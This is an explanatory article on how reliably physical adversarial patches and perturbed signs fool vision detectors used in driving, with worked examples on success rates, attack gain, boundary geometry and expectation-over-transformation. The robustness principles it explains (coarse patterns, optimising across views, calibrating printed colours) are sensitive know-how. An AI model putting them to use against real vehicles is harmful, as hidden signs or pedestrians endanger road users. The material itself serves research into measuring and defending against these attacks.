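# How reliably adversarial attacks work in the physical world

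## What a success rate counts

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the early research concerned digital images, where the attacker edits pixel values directly. In the physical world, the attacker can only change how an object looks, for instance with a printed sticker, and the position of the camera that photographs it can vary. The same altered object can fool a model from one spot but not from another a few metres away.

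Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this with stop signs. They printed full-size signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them along the driving direction of a real road, and ran the video through several object detectors. From 20 to 25 metres away, the YOLO v3 detector found a sign with one of the patterns in 38.2% of frames, compared with 80.1% for a clean sign. From 5 to 15 metres, it found the altered sign in every frame. The attack's success rate therefore depends on which frames are counted. It is 62% from 20 to 25 metres, 0% from 5 to 15 metres, and 53% in the paper's overall figure, which covers 4 to 45 metres.

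### Models, patterns and aims

A classifier gives an image one label, while a detector draws a box around each object in the image and labels it. Detectors are harder to attack. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) explain in *ShapeShifter* that the detector Faster R-CNN covers a single object with many candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes, and an attacker has to mislead the labelling in all of them.

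A perturbation is a change to pixel values or to an object's appearance. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places on or near an object to make a vision model err. Digital perturbations can be too faint for a person to notice, but patches are usually easy to see because printing and photographing lose fine detail. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) write the image that reaches the model as x + R(M(δ), c), where x is the ordinary image, δ the perturbation as designed, M the process of making it (such as printing), R the camera's re-sampling of the result, and c the conditions at that moment. The attacker designs δ and has some control over M, but the scene mostly determines c. A viewing condition is one combination of distance, angle, light, camera and background.

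In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model fully and can calculate which changes will most degrade its performance. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another whose details are unknown. Its effect on the second model depends on how alike the two models are. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, digitally perturbed 1,000 driving images to defeat one detector, and its mean average precision (a standard score for detection quality, out of 100) fell from 30.2 to 0.18. The same images lowered the score of a detector with a different design but the same feature-extracting network from 28.7 to 2.2. A detector with the original design but a different network dropped only from 31.8 to 17.0. They also drove a test car towards a printed stop sign from 50 metres away.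 The sign fooled the detector it was made for at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model in the car, which traces the outlines of objects, still found the sign at both distances.

An untargeted attack is meant to cause any wrong output, and a targeted attack is meant to cause a particular one. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes a targeted attack in which patches made a real automated driving system register a red traffic light as green. The patches worked reliably at medium distances, but weakly or not at all close up.

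A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a hiding attack in which a car approached a person holding a sheet of paper. In the control test the sheet was blank, and the detector reported the person with confidence above 0.9. When the sheet carried the patch, the detector missed the person for more than two continuous seconds over the last 4 metres of the approach. The patch worked at a similar range to the one where the YOLO v3 stop sign failed, so not all patches stop working close up.

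### What counts as a trial

A success rate is the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. Depending on the study, a trial can be an image, a video frame, a viewing condition, a repeated attempt or a target model.

In large benchmarks, the success rate is the share of images on which an attack works. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, rendered patches onto 14,651 road signs in street photographs, matching the pose and lighting of each sign, and found that existing attacks did not succeed on a majority of the images. They contrast this with rates close to 100% on simpler benchmarks. Each sign appears from wherever the photographer happened to be, so the rate describes a population of signs and views, not how an attack performs on one sign as the camera approaches it. Some studies instead report a destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stop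 being adversarial after a transformation such as printing and photographing.

The *ShapeShifter* experiments show how much the other counts can differ for a single object. Chen and colleagues used white-box access to one version of Faster R-CNN to create an untargeted perturbation, printed a stop sign with it, and drove towards the sign at 5 to 15 miles per hour while recording on a phone. Across the video's 367 frames, the detector labelled the sign a bird in 6 and did not detect it in the other 361, so the success rate by frames is 100%. The detector correctly identified an ordinary stop sign next to the printed one in every frame.

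They also photographed the printed sign indoors under 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the attack succeeded in 11, or 73%. Seen head-on, the sign registered as a clock out to 20 feet, as a stop sign at 25 feet, as nothing at 30 feet and, barely, as a stop sign again at 40 feet. Twelve of the 15 photographs were taken from 20 feet or nearer, five of them from 5 feet. The 73% therefore mostly reflects performance at close range, and including more distant positions would have produced a different rate. This is a reason to publish a fixed patch's operational envelope, the set of conditions under which it succeeds, alongside its average success rate, as Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *AdvScene*.

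When the researchers gave the same 15 photographs to seven other detectors, six reported a stop sign in all 15. The sign had a perfect success rate on video, but a very low one when measured by how many detectors it fooled.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's aim. A different sign, designed to be detected as a person, succeeded in 13 of the 15 indoor photographs (87%), but its rate was 93% if any error counts. The gap was much wider in the drive-by video, where the detector reported a person in 190 of 405 frames (47%) but a stop sign only once. The confidence threshold matters too. The team ignored detections with confidence below 30%, which made success harder than the software's default of 50% would have, because detections of the real stop sign with confidence between 30% and 50% counted against the attack.

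A large number of frames can come from very little driving. At 24 frames per second, 367 frames amount to about 15 seconds of a single drive, in one afternoon's light. Neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so a long run of successful frames is much weaker evidence than the same number of successful separate drives.

Repeated attempts are better in this respect, but studies seldom make many. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 experiments for each combination of distance and angle, with a person wearing the patch. Tests on whole cars cost more, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, made three runs per combination. Even three successes in three runs would leave the true success rate uncertain. If the runs are independent, an attack that works only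 37% of the time will succeed in all three runs in about one set out of twenty. An attack would have to work 86% of the time to achieve 20 successes out of 20 equally often.

The car tests also show that an overall success rate can hide large differences between targets. The team tried six versions of published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Because not every car recognises every sign, there were five pairings of car and sign to test, which made 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never succeeded, so the overall rate is 6.67% even though each combination's own rate was either 100% or 0%. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model. The overall rate applies to an attacker who picks a pattern and a car at random, but one who has the right pattern and knows that this car is coming can expect a rate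 close to 100%.

Success rates from different papers are comparable only if the trials and the rules for success match. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks made without access to the model's internals, finds that papers define a successful adversarial example differently depending on the constraints they enforce, such as a limit on queries to the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a per-example rate, which counts an input as broken if any of the attacks tried on it works. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of a set of images, each attack scores 50%, but the per-example rate is 100%. This rate makes sense for digital attacks, where the attacker can tailor the perturbation to each image. But it overstates how well a printed patch works, because the attacker has to commit to one pattern before any camera sees it and cannot swap it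 as the car gets closer.

### Attack gain

Even when researchers agree on what counts as a trial, some of the failures they count would have happened without the attack. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly. The attacker perturbs all 100, and the model now gets 60 wrong, including the 20 it got wrong before.

*ASP* (2018) defines the success rate as one minus the model's accuracy, which is 60% here. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, uses a fooling rate, which counts only inputs that the model classified correctly when clean. The attack made the model misclassify 40 of those 80 inputs, so the fooling rate is 50%. Attack gain is the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it under the same conditions, which is 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points. All three figures are correct, and a paper could report any of them as the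 "attack success rate".

Yuan and Zhang use attack gain for untargeted and hiding attacks because a difficult view can make a model fail even without a patch. For targeted attacks, they report the plain success rate. That seems reasonable when there are many possible labels, since a model will seldom give a clean image the attacker's chosen label by accident.

Gain is a net figure. If a perturbation corrected 5 of the 20 original errors but spoiled 45 good images, there would still be 60 errors and a gain of 40 points, but the fooling rate would rise to 56%. Measurements by Wang and colleagues of another stop-sign patch, tested on the older detector YOLO v2, suggest that this can happen in practice. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The gains and the clean average are computed from the published detection rates.

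| Distance | Clean sign missed | Patched sign missed | Attack gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | +41.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | +10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | −4.9 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | −3.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average of the nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% | +4.8 |

The paper reports an overall success rate of 71.2% for this attack, the highest of the five it tested. More than three quarters of that comes from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 missed even the clean sign in every frame. From 10 to 20 metres the detector did slightly better with the patch on, though a difference of a few points between separate videos may well be noise. The lowest rate was 5.2%, for a patch tested on Faster R-CNN. That detector found the clean sign in every frame at every distance, so the patch accounts for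 all 5.2 points. The highest- and lowest-scoring attacks therefore added about the same number of failures to those that occurred with the clean sign.

The average gain still depends on which distances are included. The patch on YOLO v2 added 41.8 points in the metre nearest the sign, 10 points over the next five metres and nothing beyond that, so the average of 4.8 points doesn't reflect its effect in any of these ranges. Gain also doesn't measure danger. Missing a clean sign at 40 metres does no harm if the detector finds it in time to brake, but missing a patched sign at braking distance may do great harm, regardless of how much the patch contributed.

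A clearly defined success rate still leaves open why success depends so much on viewing conditions when the pattern on the object never changes, and how much reliability an attacker needs. To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the detector from finding the sign throughout the part of the approach that matters, and needs system-level success, meaning a change in what the car does. An attacker who wants to trigger one false alarm may need to fool the detector only for a moment, and one who can try a hundred times with little effort or expense and no risk may be content with a 5% success rate.

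## Why a changed view undoes a perturbation

A camera records different pixel values for the same printed pattern from every position, and the model receives only those values. The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value in the image x by a fixed weight from the list w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b to get a single score, w·x + b. Suppose a positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "something else". The images that score exactly zero form the classifier's decision boundary, which is flat.

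### Margins

An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most ε lowers the score most by subtracting ε wherever the weight is positive and adding ε wherever it is negative. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that this drop grows with the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large shift in the score.

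The maximum shift is the same for every image, but clean images have different scores. The attack succeeds only if the clean image's score, called its margin, is smaller than the shift. A shift of 3 is enough for a sign that scores 2 but not for one that scores 5. This is why even a digital attack with a fixed ε may work on only some images. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, a simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong and a small neural network got 89.4% wrong, so the network still classified about one in ten correctly.

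The full shift requires every pixel change to have the right sign for its weight. When the view changes, the pattern lands on different pixels, and some changes now have the wrong sign for their weights and raise the score. If all weights are the same size and a share p of the changes still have the right sign, the shift is 2p − 1 times its original size. When p is 90%, four fifths of the shift remains; at 75%, half remains, and at 50%, none does. An image whose margin is 60% of the full shift is classified correctly again once p drops below 80%, and one whose margin is 90% of it once p drops below 95%. As the view moves away from the one the attacker planned for, the attack therefore fails first on the images with the largest margins.

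### Random and worst-case directions

A perturbation with random signs has little effect on the score, because its contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With n weights of equal size m, the typical shift is εm√n and the worst-case shift is εmn. The worst-case shift is therefore √n times as large, or about 388 times for the 224×224 colour image. This ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal, because a few large ones then dominate both sums.

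In this model, a perturbation that has lost all alignment with the weights is no more effective than random noise. Classifiers learn from photographs taken from many positions, so a clean sign tends to keep a positive score when the camera moves, while a pattern tuned to one set of pixels loses its effect.

The same ratio applies to curved boundaries if they curve little enough. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest worst-case perturbation to cross one, where d is the number of pixel values. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for two common kinds of noise.

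Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can only combine m random patterns, rather than use every direction. The smallest successful perturbation then grows by a factor of √(d/m). They tested this on four pairings of network and image collection, using 1,000 images for each. The average measured size was within 10% of the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of d.

An attacker who loses 99% of the available directions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as large. Printing and distance also remove directions, but they remove fine patterns first rather than a random selection, so the factor of ten is only a rough guide for physical attacks. It still helps explain why a patch can work at all, since a patch doesn't have to be faint and the attacker can make up for many lost directions with a stronger pattern.

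### How far past the boundary

The farther a perturbed image lies past the boundary, the more likely it is to stay on the wrong side despite camera noise. Suppose it lies a distance r past a flat boundary, and the camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can bring the image back, and that component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The image therefore stays on the wrong side with probability Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

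| Distance past the boundary | Chance that the error persists |
|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 54% |
| 0.5σ | 69% |
| 1σ | 84% |
| 2σ | 98% |

An attack that searches for the smallest possible perturbation stops as soon as the label changes, when the image is barely past the boundary. The smallest perturbations are therefore the most fragile, and a slightly larger one can be much more robust. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The nearest error they found was 0.12 from the clean image (pixel values run from 0 to 1, and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes). The network gave the wrong label a probability of 61%, which rose to 99% when they moved the image another 0.07 in the same direction. If the boundary is flat and the noise has σ = 0.05,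 the error persists 50% of the time for an image on the boundary and about 92% of the time for one 0.07 past it.

The same geometry links ordinary mistakes to adversarial ones. If a clean image is a distance d from a flat decision boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes it across with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for d gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so the error rate in random noise determines how close the nearest error is. In the paper's example, a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error only 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, because its many small random changes add up to a large distance in no particular direction.

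For boundaries of any other shape, Ford and colleagues use a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among error regions that contain the same share of noisy images, one with a flat boundary leaves the typical noisy image furthest from an error. So if a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem doesn't bound the clean image's distance from an error, which still has to be measured.

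### Distance and angle

A change of view does far more to an image than add noise. The width of a flat patch in the image, in pixels, is approximately

focal length × real width × cos(angle) / distance,

where the focal length is also in pixels and the angle is measured from head-on. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 0.3 metres wide spans 60 pixels at 5 metres and 15 pixels at 20 metres. At 20 metres and 60 degrees, it spans only 7.5.

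Each pixel records the average light from the area it covers, so stripes narrower than that area blend together. Two versions of this patch have vertical stripes that are alternately lighter and darker than the background by the same amount. The fine version has 60 stripes, each 5 millimetres wide, and the coarse version has five, each 60 millimetres wide. The table assumes that a pixel edge lines up with the edge of the patch.

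| View | Patch width covered by one pixel | Fine stripes | Coarse stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, head-on | 5 mm | full contrast | full contrast |
| 20 m, head-on | 20 mm | cancel completely | full contrast |
| 20 m, at 60° | 40 mm | cancel completely | full contrast in two pixels out of three |

Even at 5 metres, moving the camera sideways by 2.5 millimetres erases the fine stripes, because the image shifts by half a pixel and each pixel then covers half of a light stripe and half of a dark one. After another 2.5 millimetres, the pattern returns with light and dark swapped, and would move a linear score in the opposite direction. The coarse stripes, which are 12 pixels wide at this distance, lose contrast only in the pixels at their edges. In practice, lens blur removes fine detail sooner than this calculation suggests, and a detector that shrinks the camera image before processing it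 loses more.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built this limit into the design of decals meant to hide vehicles from overhead cameras. Their decal was 2 metres wide and 256 design cells across, but each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so about seven cells spanned one pixel. They blurred the design to match while optimising it, so that the attack could not depend on detail the camera would lose. In their simulated scenes, tilting the view 70 degrees from straight down reduced the visible length of a flat surface to 34%, in line with the cosine of that angle.

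Moving closer restores detail, but it can still undo an attack by changing the pattern's scale. Stripes that are 3 pixels wide at 20 metres are 12 pixels wide at 5 metres, and the early layers of a vision network respond to patterns of particular sizes in pixels. This could be one reason the traffic-light patches described earlier lost most or all of their effect close up. Consistent with this, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that some coarse perturbations worked better from the greater of two distances.

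### Light, sensors and ink

A perturbation can survive a uniform change in light. If the light halves, the pixel values of the object and the perturbation both halve. In a linear classifier with no constant term (b = 0), the score also halves but keeps its sign, so the label stays the same. With a non-zero constant, the label can change. Suppose the object contributes 2 to the score, the constant adds 4, and the perturbation subtracts 7. The total is −1 and the attack succeeds. In half the light, the object contributes 1 and the perturbation subtracts 3.5, but the constant still adds 4, so the total is 1.5 and the attack fails. Automatic exposure often prevents this by restoring the original brightness.

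Saturation, by contrast, erases information. Most image formats store values from 0 to 255, and anything brighter is recorded as 255. If a camera's values rise in proportion to the light, doubling the light should raise two stripes with values of 150 and 210 to 300 and 420. Instead, both are recorded as 255 and the pattern disappears. A glossy patch can saturate where it reflects the sun and stay intact elsewhere.

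In dim light, the pattern's contrast shrinks towards the level of the sensor's noise. Part of that noise comes from the random arrival of light and grows with the square root of the amount collected. Cutting the light to a quarter therefore halves the signal-to-noise ratio, and brightening the image afterwards amplifies both signal and noise. But a classifier tolerates a good deal of noise that is random and independent from pixel to pixel. Noise of two brightness levels out of 255 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.008, and an image only 0.016 past a flat boundary would stay misclassified 98% of the time. Sensor noise mainly threatens perturbations that barely cross the boundary. Saturation and blending can be more damaging because they weaken the whole pattern.

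Coloured light affects the red, green and blue values differently. Evening sunlight contains relatively little blue, so a pattern that relies on contrast in the blue values fades more than one that relies on red. A camera's white balance corrects some of this, but rarely all of it, and it can't correct a shadow that falls across half the patch.

Printing changes the colours before a camera captures them. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between three digital patches and their printed versions, but this figure counts even the smallest change,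 so it doesn't show how much the colours shifted. *TRAP* (2026), which describes patch attacks on robot-control models, found that colour distortion from printing, cameras and lighting generally made digitally optimised patches lose their effect. Its remedy was to photograph a printed colour chart and include the measured colour changes in the optimisation.

A smaller range of colours doesn't necessarily weaken an attack, as long as the attacker knows the range in advance. Shrestha and colleagues optimised one patch using an evenly spaced set of colours and another using only colours their printer could produce, with all other settings the same. They repeated this from three random starting points and tested the patches in rendered scenes. The printable patch was consistently stronger against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and consistently weaker against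 two of four detectors. The effect of restricting the palette therefore seems to vary from model to model. The loss that *TRAP* describes occurs instead because the printed colours aren't the ones the attacker optimised.

### Where the flat picture fails

Deep networks have curved boundaries, but near many images the curvature is slight enough for the formula for a flat boundary to work. Ford and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that made the classifier wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The clearest exception was a network trained on adversarial examples, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

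The match is approximate, and a search can always miss a closer error. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for one particular wrong label found an error at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested how well adversarial images withstand noise. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and added random noise to each image 100 times. Removing the adversarial label in every case took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, so these images were not isolated points. Clean images were much more stable, though. With the deep ImageNet network, nearly always either all 100 noisy copies of an image kept its label or all of them lost it. If a single flat boundary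 separated an adversarial image from the correct label's region, noise that averages zero would leave at least half the copies with the wrong label. The boundary near the adversarial images whose copies all lost that label therefore probably bends, or a third label's region lies close by. The comparison isn't exact, because the noise had the same average value as the perturbation rather than zero.

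How curved the boundary looks depends on the direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, shows several cross-sections near an image. The boundary curves sharply in some, is flat in another, and is very far from the image in one taken along two random directions.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this more systematically on 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly over dozens of these directions, and it usually stayed small in the directions between them. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or sit in sharp spikes of the boundary. In a further test on 50 images, the boundary was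 more curved in these adversarial directions than in random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter.

Broad error regions help an attacker because an image can change somewhat and still be misclassified. A single pattern could therefore plausibly work across many views, which is the aim of expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT optimises a perturbation's average effect over simulated viewing conditions. But Paiton and colleagues found their directions by searching for the nearest errors in very small digital images. Moving a camera one metre changes a photograph in quite different directions and by a much larger amount, and neither their measurements nor the Φ(r/σ) formula covers such changes.

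Structured changes can also have much larger effects than random noise, even when nobody designs them to fool a model. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier labelled 57% of very noisy photographs correctly. It labelled only 10% correctly when the photographs were saved with JPEG compression, although a person would struggle to see the difference.

Small changes of view can also make a network misclassify an unaltered object. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered objects that a network recognised correctly, then searched for small camera movements that would cause an error. They found one in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera's position. Small changes in lighting caused errors in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. A search picks out the worst nearby view, so a random movement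 of the same size would cause errors much less often. But a new view changes the object's margin as well as the perturbation's effect. If the margin shrinks faster than the perturbation weakens, an attack that failed from the previous position can succeed from the new one.

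## Printed images and the dispute of 2017

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images and photographed them with a phone before giving them to the model, a step that earlier tests on neural networks had seldom included. A year later, researchers disagreed about whether such results meant any danger to self-driving cars, largely because each group had made its perturbations differently and tested different camera views.

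### Photographing a flat print

Kurakin and colleagues had white-box access to Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They compared three methods of perturbing an image, each limited to changing a pixel value by at most ε. The fast method is the single step described earlier, which moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε. The basic iterative method takes many steps, each changing pixel values by one brightness level, and recalculates the directions after each step. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image.

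The team printed clean and altered images side by side, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They photographed the sheets by hand in normal indoor light, pointing the phone roughly straight at the page. Software then used the codes to correct the perspective and cut out each image at its original size. This realigned each pattern almost exactly with the pixels the attacker had planned for, so the experiment tested the effects of the printer, lens and sensor much more than those of a change in viewpoint.

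To measure how many perturbations survived, they defined the destruction rate d:

d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X′)] · C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X′)]

X is a clean image, X′ is its altered version, and T is the transformation, here printing and photographing. C equals 1 if the model labels the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and both sums run over all the images. The bottom sum counts the attack's digital successes, meaning the images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. The top sum counts how many of these images the model labels correctly after the transformation. If an attack succeeds digitally on 50 images and the model labels 20 of them correctly from the photographs, the destruction rate is 40%.

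The rate doesn't show how many images the attack caused to be misclassified in the first place, so the table also lists the attack gain. Each row comes from a different random set of 102 images, with ε set to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The gains are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Attack gain on image files (points) | Attack gain on photographs (points) | Destruction rate |
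|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 49.0 | 43.4 | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 53.0 | 23.9 | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 78.4 | 11.1 | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst on photographs. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the iterative methods' subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. Shrinking the perturbation also raised the destruction rate, from 12.5% at ε = 16 to 61.1% at ε = 2 with the fast method. Some of these rates are based on only about 50 images, because an image counts only if the attack worked on the file. Even so, the gap between the first and last rows is far too large to be due to chance.

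In a second experiment, the attacker could choose the images. The team kept only those that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, when altered. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the fast method at ε = 16, but rose to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. The fall fits the expectation that confident errors survive better because they should lie further past the decision boundary. To explain the rises, the researchers suggest that iterative methods often reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes that a photograph disrupts. The Φ(r/σ) formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes independent noise in each pixel, while blur removes the fine detail on which such combinations depend.

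Some of the remaining errors weren't due to the attack. In this second experiment, the network had labelled every clean file correctly but misclassified 4% to 23% of the clean photographs, depending on the test. With the least-likely-class method at ε = 2, it misclassified 6.9% of the altered photographs and 7.8% of the clean ones, so the perturbation no longer had a measurable effect.

Simulated changes to 1,000 image files helped to separate the causes. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative perturbations, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones. This fits the earlier argument that a uniform change in light harms perturbations less than a loss of detail does.

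None of the three methods accounted for the printer or the camera, so Kurakin and colleagues regarded the methods' success rates as a lower bound on what a purpose-built attack could achieve.

### Two distances

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues objected that such experiments left out camera movement. As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records the sign from many distances and angles, and Lu's group expected a perturbation to work from only a small range of them.

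They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car. They cropped 100 signs from these photographs and made three perturbed versions of each against the YOLO detector, one with each of three methods. They did the same for 30 other signs against a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves. The fast and iterative methods used an ε of 51 brightness levels, a deliberately large value meant to favour the attacker. The third method, L-BFGS, searches for a small perturbation that produces the wrong output. They printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign. They then ran YOLO on all the photographs, including those of the signs perturbed against the classifier, to measure whether those perturbations transfer to a detector.

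| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, detector set | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast, against detector | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative, against detector | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS, against detector | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Clean, classifier set | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Fast, against classifier | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
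| Iterative, against classifier | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS, against classifier | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on the detector worked fairly well at 0.5 metres and hardly at all at 1.5 metres, where its destruction rate was 86%. The fast attack on the classifier worked better at the greater distance. YOLO detected its signs 70% as often as the clean ones at 0.5 metres but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to the patterns made against the detector being fine, so that they blended away at 1.5 metres, while those made against the classifier were coarser and more visible there. They concluded that each perturbation works best at some particular distance, although two distances are too few to locate it.

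The clean prints are a weak baseline because YOLO missed about a third of them at 0.5 metres and about 70% at 1.5 metres, leaving fewer signs for an attack to hide. The attack gain of the fast attack on the classifier barely changed, from 20 points at 0.5 metres to 23 at 1.5 metres. Its relative detection fell from 70% to 23% mainly because YOLO found far fewer clean signs at the greater distance.

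The destruction rates account for this better than the formula suggests. Lu and colleagues print the same formula as Kurakin and colleagues, but their own figures fit a different denominator, the number of clean prints that YOLO detected from the same distance. The iterative attack's 32% matches 21 of 65 signs and its 86% matches 24 of 28, while the 22% for the fast attack on the classifier matches 2 of 9. If they counted this way, the iterative attack hid 44 of the 65 signs that YOLO could otherwise detect at 0.5 metres, but only 4 of 28 at 1.5 metres.

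Part of that drop may come from counting only the 28 signs that YOLO could find from further away, which were presumably the easiest to detect, with the largest margins, and so the hardest to hide. The fast attack on the classifier faced the same disadvantage and still hid a larger share at the greater distance, 7 of 9 signs compared with 6 of 20. This supports the coarseness explanation, but the sample at that distance was only nine signs.

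The team also fixed perturbed posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with YOLO processing two frames a second. YOLO handled most of the perturbed signs as it had the clean prints. In one case it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could deal with such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. This corrects brief failures, but not a pattern that keeps fooling the detector over most of the distance in which the car has to decide.

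Two features of the experiment limit how far its pessimistic conclusion about attacks applies. The authors attacked YOLO by trying to push the detector's whole output towards zero, including box coordinates, and acknowledged that this wasted effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs. More importantly, they optimised each perturbation for a single digital view. They ended by asking whether anyone could construct an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions.

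### Optimising for many views at once

An answer for classifiers came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who introduced expectation over transformation. EOT looks for the altered image or surface x′ that maximises

E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ].

Here x is the original object, x′ is the altered one, and T is a set of viewing conditions with a probability for each. Each t drawn from T turns the object into the image a camera would record, for instance after a rotation and a change of light. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label y for that image. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.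 E is the average over T. In practice, the algorithm draws a new sample of views at each step and adjusts x′ to improve the average over that sample.

A small example with a linear classifier shows why this finds a different pattern. Suppose an attacker can darken any of three parts of a sign, and that darkening each one changes the "stop sign" score as follows.

| Change | Effect in view A | Effect in view B |
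|---|---|---|
| Darken part 1 | −3 | +3 |
| Darken part 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Darken part 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Darken all three | −7 | −1 |
| Darken parts 2 and 3 | −4 | −4 |

An attacker who considers only view A darkens all three parts. If the clean sign scores 3 in both views, this attack succeeds in view A but fails in view B. Darkening part 1 has no effect on the score averaged over the two views but makes the change more visible, so EOT leaves part 1 unchanged. The resulting pattern is weaker in view A but succeeds in both views.

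The averaged pattern shifts the score less in the best view than the single-view pattern does. If the clean sign scored 5, the single-view pattern would still succeed in view A, while the averaged one would fail in both views unless the attacker could make larger changes. Athalye and colleagues found in practice that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

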